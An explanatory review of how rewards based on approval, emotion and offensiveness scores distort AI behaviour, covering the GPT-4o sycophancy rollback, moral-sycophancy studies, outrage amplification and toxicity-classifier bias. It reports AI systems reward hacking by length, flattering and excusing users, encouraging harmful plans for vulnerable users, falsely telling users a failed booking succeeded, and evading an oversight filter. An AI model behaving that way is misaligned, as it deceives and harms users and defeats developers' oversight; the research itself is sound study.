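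When the researchers used WorldPM to train a chatbot, its replies quickly grew until they reached the maximum length. The preferred replies in the training data were usually longer, and WorldPM had learned to reward length itself. A manual check confirmed that longer replies were often better, so length was a reasonable clue to quality among ordinary replies, but not once the chatbot could raise its reward just by writing more. With the generative judge, the reward rose steadily and the researchers did not see this problem.

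They also had WorldPM compare each reply with a reference answer, which delayed the start of reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing WorldPM's continuous score with a yes-or-no reward also delayed it, possibly because a yes-or-no reward gives a chatbot no extra credit for far exceeding the reference. The generative judge was more stable than WorldPM, but the reason is unclear because the two differed in size as well as in the use of written reasoning.

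Another pair of reward models supports the conclusion that test-set accuracy is not enough. Zhang and colleagues trained two judges to tell human messages from machine-written ones. The first saw only the message and was right 90.8% of the time. The second also saw the conversation and was right 89.5% of the time. On examples chosen to be especially difficult, the first scored 90.6% and the second 31.3%. Yet training against the first judge led to severe reward hacking, in which the model wrote natural-sounding messages that ignored the logic of the conversation. The researchers considered only the second judge usable for training.

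The trained chatbot, Echo-N1, met the simulated user's emotional needs in 14 of 30 conversations, while the model it started from did so in none. The empathy judge was also trained to consider each user's preferences and sensitivities, so a design that prevents overly long replies could still reward a short, well-chosen excuse.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used each week. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

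OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with the GPT‑4o update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

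OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the problem. OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It still considers the thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

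OpenAI says that the model flattered people and also validated doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A test for excessive cheerfulness could therefore have missed much of the problem. Someone who is furious with their partner may approve of a reply that makes them angrier, so rewarding approval can favor replies that provoke unpleasant feelings as well as pleasant ones.

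OpenAI had several chances to catch this before release. The model generally did well on standard evaluations of its behavior, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI decided to launch because the users' reactions were positive.

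The live test could not provide an independent check on the new reward because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The test also measured preferences between replies and usage patterns. If users rate replies more highly for agreeing with them, agreement will raise both the reward and the test results. The expert testers provided different evidence, but OpenAI gave it less weight than users' reactions.

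After restoring the old version, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even if live tests looked good. It also planned more interactive testing and an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. It said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

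In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help when a comforting reply causes trouble for the user later. For example, the user with the hidden debt might regret the excuse if the partner finds out. But if the partner never does, the user could remain satisfied for years, and the reward would still not account for the deceived partner.

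### Later work with user feedback

Meta continued to study emotional reactions while building chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried models that predicted hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found the data noisy even after extensive filtering, and based their main reward on trained annotators' comparisons instead. They kept only the models that predicted a thumbs-up or a continued conversation, and used them to select training examples. They say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question.

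Rewarding heart reactions and rewarding continued conversation can favor opposite behavior. Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye when trained on hearts, while a reward for continued conversation would discourage it from ending the chat. For the user with the debt, the heart reward could favor a comforting farewell and the other reward a prolonged discussion of their feelings, but neither would directly favor encouraging them to tell their partner.

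Nie and colleagues used trained annotators but still asked them to rank replies by how engaging they were. In week-long live tests, seven of eight new models increased engagement, by as much as 19.4% on a measure of its depth. These results do not show whether the company's characters gave good moral advice, because engagement does not measure that.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) studies a small language model that learns from its users' feedback. It recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. It also suggests ignoring unclear reactions and adding verified outcomes where possible. Actions may be more informative than polite thanks, since a customer may thank a shopping assistant and then buy nothing, or return the item a week later.

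Moral advice rarely has such a clear outcome. Right after reading the reply, the user with the hidden debt can tell whether it was comforting, but not how the partner will react to learning the truth. That reaction may come months later, and even then it would be imperfect evidence, because a partner might forgive a serious deception or end the relationship over a minor one.

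## Does rewarding approval lead models to excuse users' wrongdoing?

People who ask a chatbot whether they behaved badly often hope to hear that they did not. Telling them so because they want to hear it is called moral sycophancy. Researchers have good evidence that language models excuse people too readily and that people approve of the excuses, but less evidence that training on approval is the main cause.

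### How often do models side with the user?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader term "social sycophancy" for replies that affirm users themselves, including their actions and self-image. Such a reply can affirm users while contradicting what they say, as when someone writes that they think they did something wrong and the chatbot answers that they did what was right for them.

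In the expanded version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with people. Among replies that took a clear position, the models explicitly affirmed the user's action 49% more often overall than people did.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average rate was 48% higher, which probably means 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. The models also affirmed the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all chosen because the community had blamed the poster. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models affirmed the act 47% of the time.

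The news site The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o told the poster they were not in the wrong, praised their intention to clean up and blamed the park.

The 47% figure for harmful acts covers only statements on which a model took a clear position. A typical model did so on about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the full set. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so counting only explicit endorsements may understate the problem.

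The Reddit posts can reveal excessive leniency but not excessive harshness, because a model that condemned everybody would agree with the community in all 2,000 cases. The forum's verdicts may also reflect its own norms, although the result held with judgments from online crowdworkers instead.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, avoid this reliance on outside verdicts by comparing each model with itself. They gave seven models 200 posts from the same forum, first asking the model to evaluate the narrator's actions as a stranger's, then sending the same post as a message from the user. In one post, a juror recognizes the defendant as a bully from college, hides this from the court and pushes the other jurors toward a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when the juror was a stranger, but responded much more gently when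 the juror was the user.

When judging strangers, the models blamed the narrator in 58% to 94% of posts. When the narrator was the user, they withheld 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (a Llama model) of these critical verdicts. Changes in the opposite direction were much rarer. Some of the gap may come from the prompts rather than from leniency toward users, because the researchers asked for an evaluation only in the stranger version. A model given a story with no instructions may reasonably do something other than judge it.

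This explanation cannot account for the effect of the user's recent mood, because Li and colleagues added that information without changing the rest of the message. Telling the models that the user had been lonely raised the share of critical verdicts they withheld by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Distress raised it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8. For a model that already withheld 35%, the average effect of loneliness would raise the share to about 48%.

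Of the studies of AI models in this area, this one is most similar to the disgust experiments. The added mood is incidental affect, because a juror's loneliness does not make it more acceptable to deceive a court. The effect of joy also suggests that something other than pity is involved. Perhaps any mention of the user's feelings makes a model respond more like a companion than an adviser.

Withholding criticism is different from approving. Li and colleagues could distinguish the two in a second set of posts, which expressed unpopular opinions, because they also recorded replies that took no stance. When a model disagreed with an opinion in the stranger version, a negative mood mostly led it to take no stance and rarely to agree. The moral posts had only two labels, so a reply that avoided the question probably counted as clearing the user.

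### What does an affirming reply do to people?

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts where the Reddit community had blamed the poster, then read a reply that affirmed or criticized their conduct. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot set up to affirm or criticize their conduct. The table shows the estimated effect of affirmation compared with criticism, in points on seven-point scales.

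| | Imagined conflict, varied style | Imagined conflict, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

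Repairing the relationship meant actions such as apologizing or changing one's own behavior. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined conflict. In these messages, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

People who received affirmation also had more trust in the adviser's competence and integrity. Some described the affirming chatbot as objective, fair or honest. This suggests that users may not notice flattery and rate it lower, as some developers hope.

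The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. In the debt case, if a reply discusses only the user's stress and not the partner, the user may see less reason to confess.

In one of the experiments, some participants read a warm, human-like reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so making a chatbot sound less affectionate probably wouldn't protect users from being misled by its excuses. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a human made them trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

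These experiments had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from affirmation making people more certain and how much from criticism making them less certain. In the live chats, nobody independently judged who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right, and an apology from them would not have been an improvement. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, but did not check whether they did it.

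The most important result for reward modeling is that people gave higher quality ratings to replies that made them less willing to put things right. If raters or users do the same when their choices become training data, they will create the mixed-pair bias that leads reward models to reward excuses. But each participant rated only one kind of reply, so the study does not show how often someone who saw both would choose the excuse.

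### Does training on approval cause the excuses?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. In a therapy-like setting, the users described something harmful they wanted to do and gave positive feedback when the model encouraged them. The model had already had safety training and at first responded responsibly, but within a few rounds of training on the feedback, it was encouraging the harmful plans.

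Real users would not all react like this, so the researchers had most simulated users reward sound advice instead. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model identified them from context and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A developer could easily miss a problem confined to 2% of users. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from that group. Williams and colleagues also found that models that behaved harmfully often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language than before training.

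The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful advice in the therapy setting. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In one setting, though, an assistant had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk them out of booking instead, which is harder to recognize as misconduct.

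When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

This is the clearest demonstration that training on approval can corrupt a model's advice, but the researchers told the simulated users what to reward. The study therefore shows how training on such feedback changes a model but doesn't measure how many real users would give it. The scenarios also involved things users wanted to do, so applying the result to excuses for past wrongs is an inference. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it cannot adapt to that person as it can to a user. Rewards based on users' own reactions are riskier in this respect.

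Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether approval explains the sycophancy of ordinary models. They studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. A model first learns to imitate example conversations, in supervised fine-tuning, and later goes through preference training. Across three tests, the models were on average about as sycophantic before preference training as at the end of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

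In one test, each model was asked for a one-word verdict on the 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had blamed the poster. The table shows how often each model cleared the poster.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 82% | 54% | 66% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88% | 91% | 90% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 99% | 99% |

All three models judged most of the posters not at fault before any preference training, so removing approval from the training signal would not stop a model from excusing people. In SmolLM3, preference training made the model excuse posters less often.

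Percentage points can understate an effect when a behavior is already very common. Tülu 3's rise from 95.2% to 99.1% multiplies the odds of clearing the poster by about 5.6. Preference training may have pushed Tülu 3 quite hard toward excusing posters, even though few critical verdicts were left to change. For OLMo 3, the odds rose by only about a quarter.

Tülu 3's results are also hard to interpret as flattery. When Yang and colleagues gave it conflicts told from each side in turn, the final version cleared both people in 99.7% of cases. A model that had only learned to produce the "not at fault" label would get the same result, whoever was asking. Also presenting each story as a stranger's, as Li and colleagues did, could rule this out.

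In longer replies to the blamed posters, preference training had a clearer effect on evasiveness. The share of replies that avoided direct guidance rose from 66% to 84% in OLMo 3 and from 67% to 83% in Tülu 3, though it fell slightly in SmolLM3. In all three models, a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy was also stronger in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones.

Approval may also have influenced the earlier stage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training. A small model could learn to excuse people by imitating replies that a larger model learned to give because raters liked them. The researchers cannot trace that influence because the developers of the larger models have not released their training details.

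### Can training for warmth change what a model says?

Training a model to imitate warm replies can affect its accuracy even without any reward. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style meant to preserve their content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

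Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, 11 points when they stated a false belief, and 5.24 points when they expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness did not change the increase significantly.

To check whether fine-tuning itself had caused the extra errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. Warm replies were also shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

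These were supervised experiments on factual questions, so they are only indirect evidence about whether rewarding warmth would corrupt moral advice. Moral verdicts might be easier to distort, because a verdict on the hidden debt depends on judgment, while the model can check an answer about a medicine against what it learned in training. The experiments did not test this possibility.

Ibrahim and colleagues' definition of warmth included validating language as well as empathy and informality. Some of the extra errors may have come from the models learning to validate people, which is close to agreeing with them. A friendly style that never validated claims might have done less harm.

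Still, the experiment shows how tone could matter even though it did not sway the people in the study by Cheng and colleagues. If a model learns to sound warm from text in which warm people avoid contradicting others, it may produce more excuses, even if warm wording doesn't make a given excuse more persuasive.

### Can a reply comfort someone without excusing them?

A chatbot that sternly judged every confession would also fail its users. Someone who feels awful about hiding a debt from their partner for months may need comfort before they can think about what to say.

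In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) distinguish empathic support from endorsement. "It makes sense that you were ashamed" validates a feeling, while "You had every right to keep it to yourself" endorses an act. Readers can take some common phrases, such as "anyone would have done the same", as either an explanation or an excuse. Anderson and colleagues argue that models learn to confuse support with endorsement because short-term preference labels reward affirmation in general. They also warn against paternalism, and want a chatbot that challenges its users to explain its reasons and let them overrule it.

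Researchers can also mistake emotional support for moral approval when they measure sycophancy. One test that Yang and colleagues used counts a reply as sycophantic if it validates the emotions of a poster whom the community blamed. By that measure, 82% of replies from OLMo 3's final version were sycophantic, compared with 7% of human replies. But the test would also count a reply as sycophantic if it comforted the poster and then plainly told them they were wrong.

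*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores sycophancy and "calibrated validation" separately. The sycophancy scale covers whether a model keeps to the evidence under pressure and whether its praise and blame are proportionate. The calibrated validation scale covers whether it acknowledges what the user has shared, describes it accurately and leaves personal decisions to the user. In each conversation, a simulated user sends five messages and adapts to the model's answers. One such user, anxious about a performance review, presses the model to help justify manipulated test data.

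The judge, another language model, assesses how serious a failure is by checking what would change if part of the reply were removed. For sycophancy, it checks whether the recommendation would change without the sentence most favorable to the user. For validation, it checks whether the reply would still address this particular person without the warm words. The excusing reply about the debt would do very badly on the sycophancy scale, because the favorable claim is its whole point. A reply that said only "Hiding the debt was wrong and you should tell your partner" would do well on that scale but fail on validation.

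Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight recent models. With an ordinary prompt, the models' failure rates on sycophancy ranged from 26.2% of the relevant conversations (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). About a third of these failures were severe. Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic model, was also the coldest, failing on validation in 26.4% of conversations, while each of the other seven did so in at most 5.5%.

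These figures do not measure how often the models flatter people in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that a test model had failed. The conversations cover mistaken beliefs and poor work as well as wrongdoing, so a model can fail without excusing bad conduct. However, failures were most common in conversations about family and friends, which would include confessions like the one about the debt.

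In longer conversations, 94% of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited came after the model's first reply. Under continued pressure, the models tended to give up positions they had already taken. This makes it less likely that a chatbot that withholds criticism from a distressed user in a single reply is only waiting for a better moment to raise it.

Instructing the models to put accuracy first made all eight much less sycophantic. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, and GPT-6-Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. A test of sycophancy alone would have shown only this improvement. But validation failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6-Astra. All eight models became colder, five of them by a statistically significant amount, and about half of the new failures were severe.

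The researchers then tested a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth on four of the models. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on sycophancy in 24.9% of conversations and GPT-6-Astra in 8.2%, while none of the four failed on validation more often than with the ordinary prompt. Sycophancy was still 5 to 18 points higher than under the accuracy prompt. The researchers had tuned the new prompt to their scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the results show that these models can often comfort people without giving in to them when the instructions ask for both.

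## What happens when outrage is rewarded or offensive tone is penalized?

Social media companies have in effect rewarded outrage for years, and developers of moderation tools and chatbots often penalize text that sounds offensive. Both practices have gone wrong in ways that matter for moral evaluation, even though anger is closer to moral condemnation than approval or warmth is and might therefore seem a better guide to wrongness.

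### How likes teach people to express outrage

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Twitter users learn to express outrage from the feedback they get. The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labeled tweets. A tweet counted as outrage if it responded to a perceived moral violation with feelings such as anger, disgust or contempt, and blamed somebody or called for punishment. The classifier was right 75% of the time. It agreed with a classifier of negative sentiment in only 29% of cases, so negative sentiment would have been a poor substitute for outrage.

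The researchers applied the classifier to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people who had posted about either a contentious Supreme Court nomination or an airline's forcible removal of a passenger. When the likes and shares for users' outraged tweets doubled, they expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. Someone who normally posts ten outraged tweets a day would post 0.2 to 0.3 more. The effect is small, but it could add up over years of posting.

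In Cushman's formula, the gap between actual and expected reward drives learning. Brady and colleagues estimated this gap by subtracting a user's average feedback over the preceding week from the latest day's feedback. A user who usually gets five likes and shares and then gets eight has a gap of +3. Better feedback than usual predicted more outrage the next day, while worse feedback had no consistent effect, perhaps because people notice likes more easily than their absence. If so, outrage may be easier to learn online than to unlearn. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* found that similar learning models fit people's posting behavior in four large datasets.

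Users with ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers accounted for the users' own ideology. But people prone to outrage may choose such networks, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants first read 12 tweets from an invented network. Three-quarters of the tweets expressed outrage for one group, and none did for the other. In each of 30 rounds, participants then chose one of two tweets to share and saw how many likes it received.

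In the first round of the first experiment, people who had read the outraged feed preferred outraged tweets by about 5 to 1, while the others preferred neutral tweets by 1.7 to 1. Outraged tweets earned more likes, and both groups gradually chose them more often. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes in the neutral network, and people there learned to choose them instead.

Participants shared tweets that strangers had written and could earn a bonus for likes, so they could have learned which tweets got likes without feeling any anger. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the expression of outrage, not the emotion itself.

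### Facebook's angry face

Facebook built emotional reactions into the formula that ranks posts in users' feeds. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* investigation drawing on internal documents, reports that starting in 2017, a click on "love," "haha," "wow," "sad" or "angry" counted as much as five likes. A post with 100 likes would earn 100 points from these buttons, while one with 20 likes and 30 angry reactions would earn 170.

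Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized the *Post* for emphasizing anger when all five new reactions received the extra weight. The criticism is fair, but Facebook's formula was still flawed because it measured how strongly people reacted without distinguishing between their emotions.

According to a 2020 document, users clicked the angry face 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion on "like". Even if each angry face counted as much as four likes, angry faces would have supplied less than 2% of the combined points from those three buttons. But in 2019, Facebook's data scientists found them much more often on misinformation, toxic political content and low-quality news. A 2019 report described by Nieman Lab (2021) found that Facebook's new ranking system had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

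The angry face also doesn't show what somebody is angry about. A user might click it because a post reports an injustice or because the post itself is a lie. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged users to click it to signal dislike, although clicking it made Facebook show them more posts of that kind.

Penalties did not reliably move suspect posts down the feed, because a post's score had no upper limit. Facebook could halve a suspect post's score, but Merrill and Oremus report that a few posts scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

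Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to that of four likes in 2018, and to one and a half likes in 2020. In September 2020, it cut the weight of the angry face to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not change. Facebook changed other signals in the same overhaul, so the angry face's lower weight may not explain the whole improvement.

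### What people engage with and what they say they want

A ranking system can favor anger even when users have no angry button. In early 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, share, linger or otherwise engage. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), 806 users rated the first ten tweets that this system would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed, with the two sets mixed in random order.

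The tweets the system selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt angrier and thought worse of their opponents after reading the selected tweets.

When the researchers asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the system's selection only slightly higher overall than the recent tweets (0.06 standard deviations), and they rated its political tweets lower (−0.18). People evidently engage with some angry political tweets that they would rather not see.

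Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility overall, but hostility fell mainly because attacks on the reader's own side became rarer. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Such a small pool of tweets may have contained little civil content from opponents. But the result suggests that asking people for a considered preference does not make it impartial. Someone may want to see unfair attacks on their opponents but not fair criticism of their own party.

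The researchers also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced attacks on opponents without showing people more content from their own side.

### Language models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, directly on audience approval. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life histories, who read two versions, gave their thoughts and picked one. El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the version the majority picked.

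The table shows results from a variant in which the models also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference to the audience. GPT-4o judged which messages were deceptive, inflammatory or harmful.

| Setting | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Deceptive messages, before and after | Other harmful messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
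| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | – |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | – |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populist rhetoric: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populist rhetoric: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Unsafe encouragement: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Unsafe encouragement: 1.0% → 1.4% |

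In one example, the original model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution. After training, its statement attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution."

Some of these changes are tiny. Qwen produced only about four more misleading sales pitches across 1,024 products. Llama's social media posts became less deceptive, contrary to the general pattern. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of life histories, populism and misleading sales claims still rose, but disinformation in the election messages did not change on average. The rise in populism is the most consistent result, but populism is also the hardest of these behaviors to call a moral failure. El and Zou accept that it can express genuine public sentiment, but they count it as misalignment because it often oversimplifies issues, undermines trust in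 institutions without evidence and sets groups against each other.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The researchers did not test the campaign statements on people, who might know enough to reject a false claim.

The simulated voters' preferences taught the models to attack somebody else, even though the voters were not expressing anger. Something similar could happen with moral advice, which the experiment did not include. A user who hid a debt from their partner might welcome a reply that calls the partner controlling. That reply would contain plenty of moral condemnation, but of the person who was deceived.

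### Penalizing words that sound offensive

A developer who wants less hostility can subtract a penalty from the reward. A toxicity classifier estimates how offensive a text is, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. If $q$ is a reply's original reward and $t$ is its toxicity score, the new reward could be

$$r = q - \lambda t,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This works only if $t$ measures harm, and older classifiers often responded to dialect and to mentions of minorities.

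*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews earlier findings of bias in toxicity classifiers. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English. Another team found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. In 2021, researchers reported that a popular toxicity service scored many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

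Some of the bias came from the raters who labeled the data. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. For these raters, a feeling of offense was a poor guide to harm.

*How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a toxicity model flagged harmless posts in African American English more often than harmless posts in standard English at nearly every cutoff. The median score for the African American English posts was only about 0.05, so a filter with a high cutoff would let most of them through.

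A penalty during training has no cutoff, so even low scores can matter. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give either of two inoffensive replies of the same quality, one in African American English with a toxicity score of 0.05 and one in standard English with a score of 0. If $\lambda = 2$, the dialect reply loses 0.1 points of reward. At $\beta = 3$, training multiplies its odds by $e^{-0.3}$, which lowers its share from 50% to about 43%.

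Reward models can introduce a dialect bias without any toxicity penalty. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software rules to convert prompts and replies into African American Language, their term for the dialect. They then tested whether 17 reward models still chose the better reply. Accuracy fell by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 12 models. In one case, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model favored a refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but a reply that revealed the PIN when the text was in African American Language.

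All 17 models also gave the converted replies lower scores. On human-written texts, however, six models favored mainstream English, nine favored African American Language and two showed no clear preference. The models may have penalized some converted replies for sounding unnatural.

Yang (2026) also found a mixed pattern in *The Dialect Tax*. Ten reward models scored the same answers to reasoning problems written in standard and African American English. Eight showed a significant preference, but its direction depended on the topic. On average, standard English scored higher on algorithm problems, while African American English scored higher on logic and planning. The differences were small. When the models scored isolated pieces of words, those found only in dialect texts scored higher than those found only in standard texts.

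Current reward models therefore do not simply penalize dialect words, and changing the scores of all replies to a prompt equally would not affect training. The more serious risk is that a user's dialect makes a reward model rank the wrong reply first, as it did with the iPhone PIN.

### Cruelty in polite language

People can also express contempt without using offensive words. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting toxic French text, includes a category called "deceptive benevolence," in which a writer makes a hateful proposal sound kind or reasonable. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) found that language models could produce racial stereotypes, such as describing people as unintelligent or lazy, and still get low toxicity scores. The researchers had deliberately corrupted the models' training data, so the result shows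 that a classifier can miss these stereotypes but doesn't measure how often ordinary models produce them.

Using a language model as the judge does not fully solve the problem. *When to Invoke* (2026) notes that language models can still show bias when they score text that mentions demographic groups. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which GPT-4o frequently misread hateful metaphors. It also describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to produce indirect hate that standard classifiers missed. The researchers were trying to evade the classifiers, but an ordinary toxicity penalty creates a similar incentive, since a policy can raise its reward by making an insult more polite.

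Efforts to reduce explicit toxicity can still reduce indirect toxicity. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used a classifier for indirect toxicity to measure its rate in a small language model. Word filtering lowered the measured rate from 56% to 46%, and a method based on how training data influence a model's output lowered it to 23%.

### When does anger point to a real wrong?

Anger may be the most informative part of a complaint. Suppose the deceived partner discovers the debt and, swearing heavily, tells a chatbot that the user is a liar who let them plan a future with money that did not exist. The user's account is polite and says that they kept quiet to spare the partner worry. A toxicity classifier would probably score the partner's message as more toxic, although the user deceived the partner. A chatbot trained to avoid harsh language might then describe months of lying as a communication problem.

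One Facebook employee similarly pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. Brady and colleagues cite evidence that outrage motivates people to punish wrongdoing, cooperate and take collective action. They also cite research showing that men gain more status from anger than women do, and that anger mobilizes White people more than Black people in politics. Rewarding anger that wins support could therefore favor people whose anger is already better received.

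These studies suggest that what makes anger change is the clearest sign of whether it is informative or performed for an audience, though they did not measure whether anyone's outrage was merited. In the experiments with invented networks, likes led people to choose outraged tweets more often, even though they had learned nothing new about the political issues. Informative anger should respond more to facts about the conduct, such as whether the user really hid the debt, than to approval.

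Sincere anger can rest on a false belief. Some of the tweets used to train the outrage classifier concerned a 2019 video in which high school students appeared to harass a Native American man. Later footage suggested a more complicated encounter, and several news outlets issued retractions. Angry reactions on Facebook were also especially common on posts containing misinformation. Such errors can be found by checking what happened, but not by measuring the anger more precisely.

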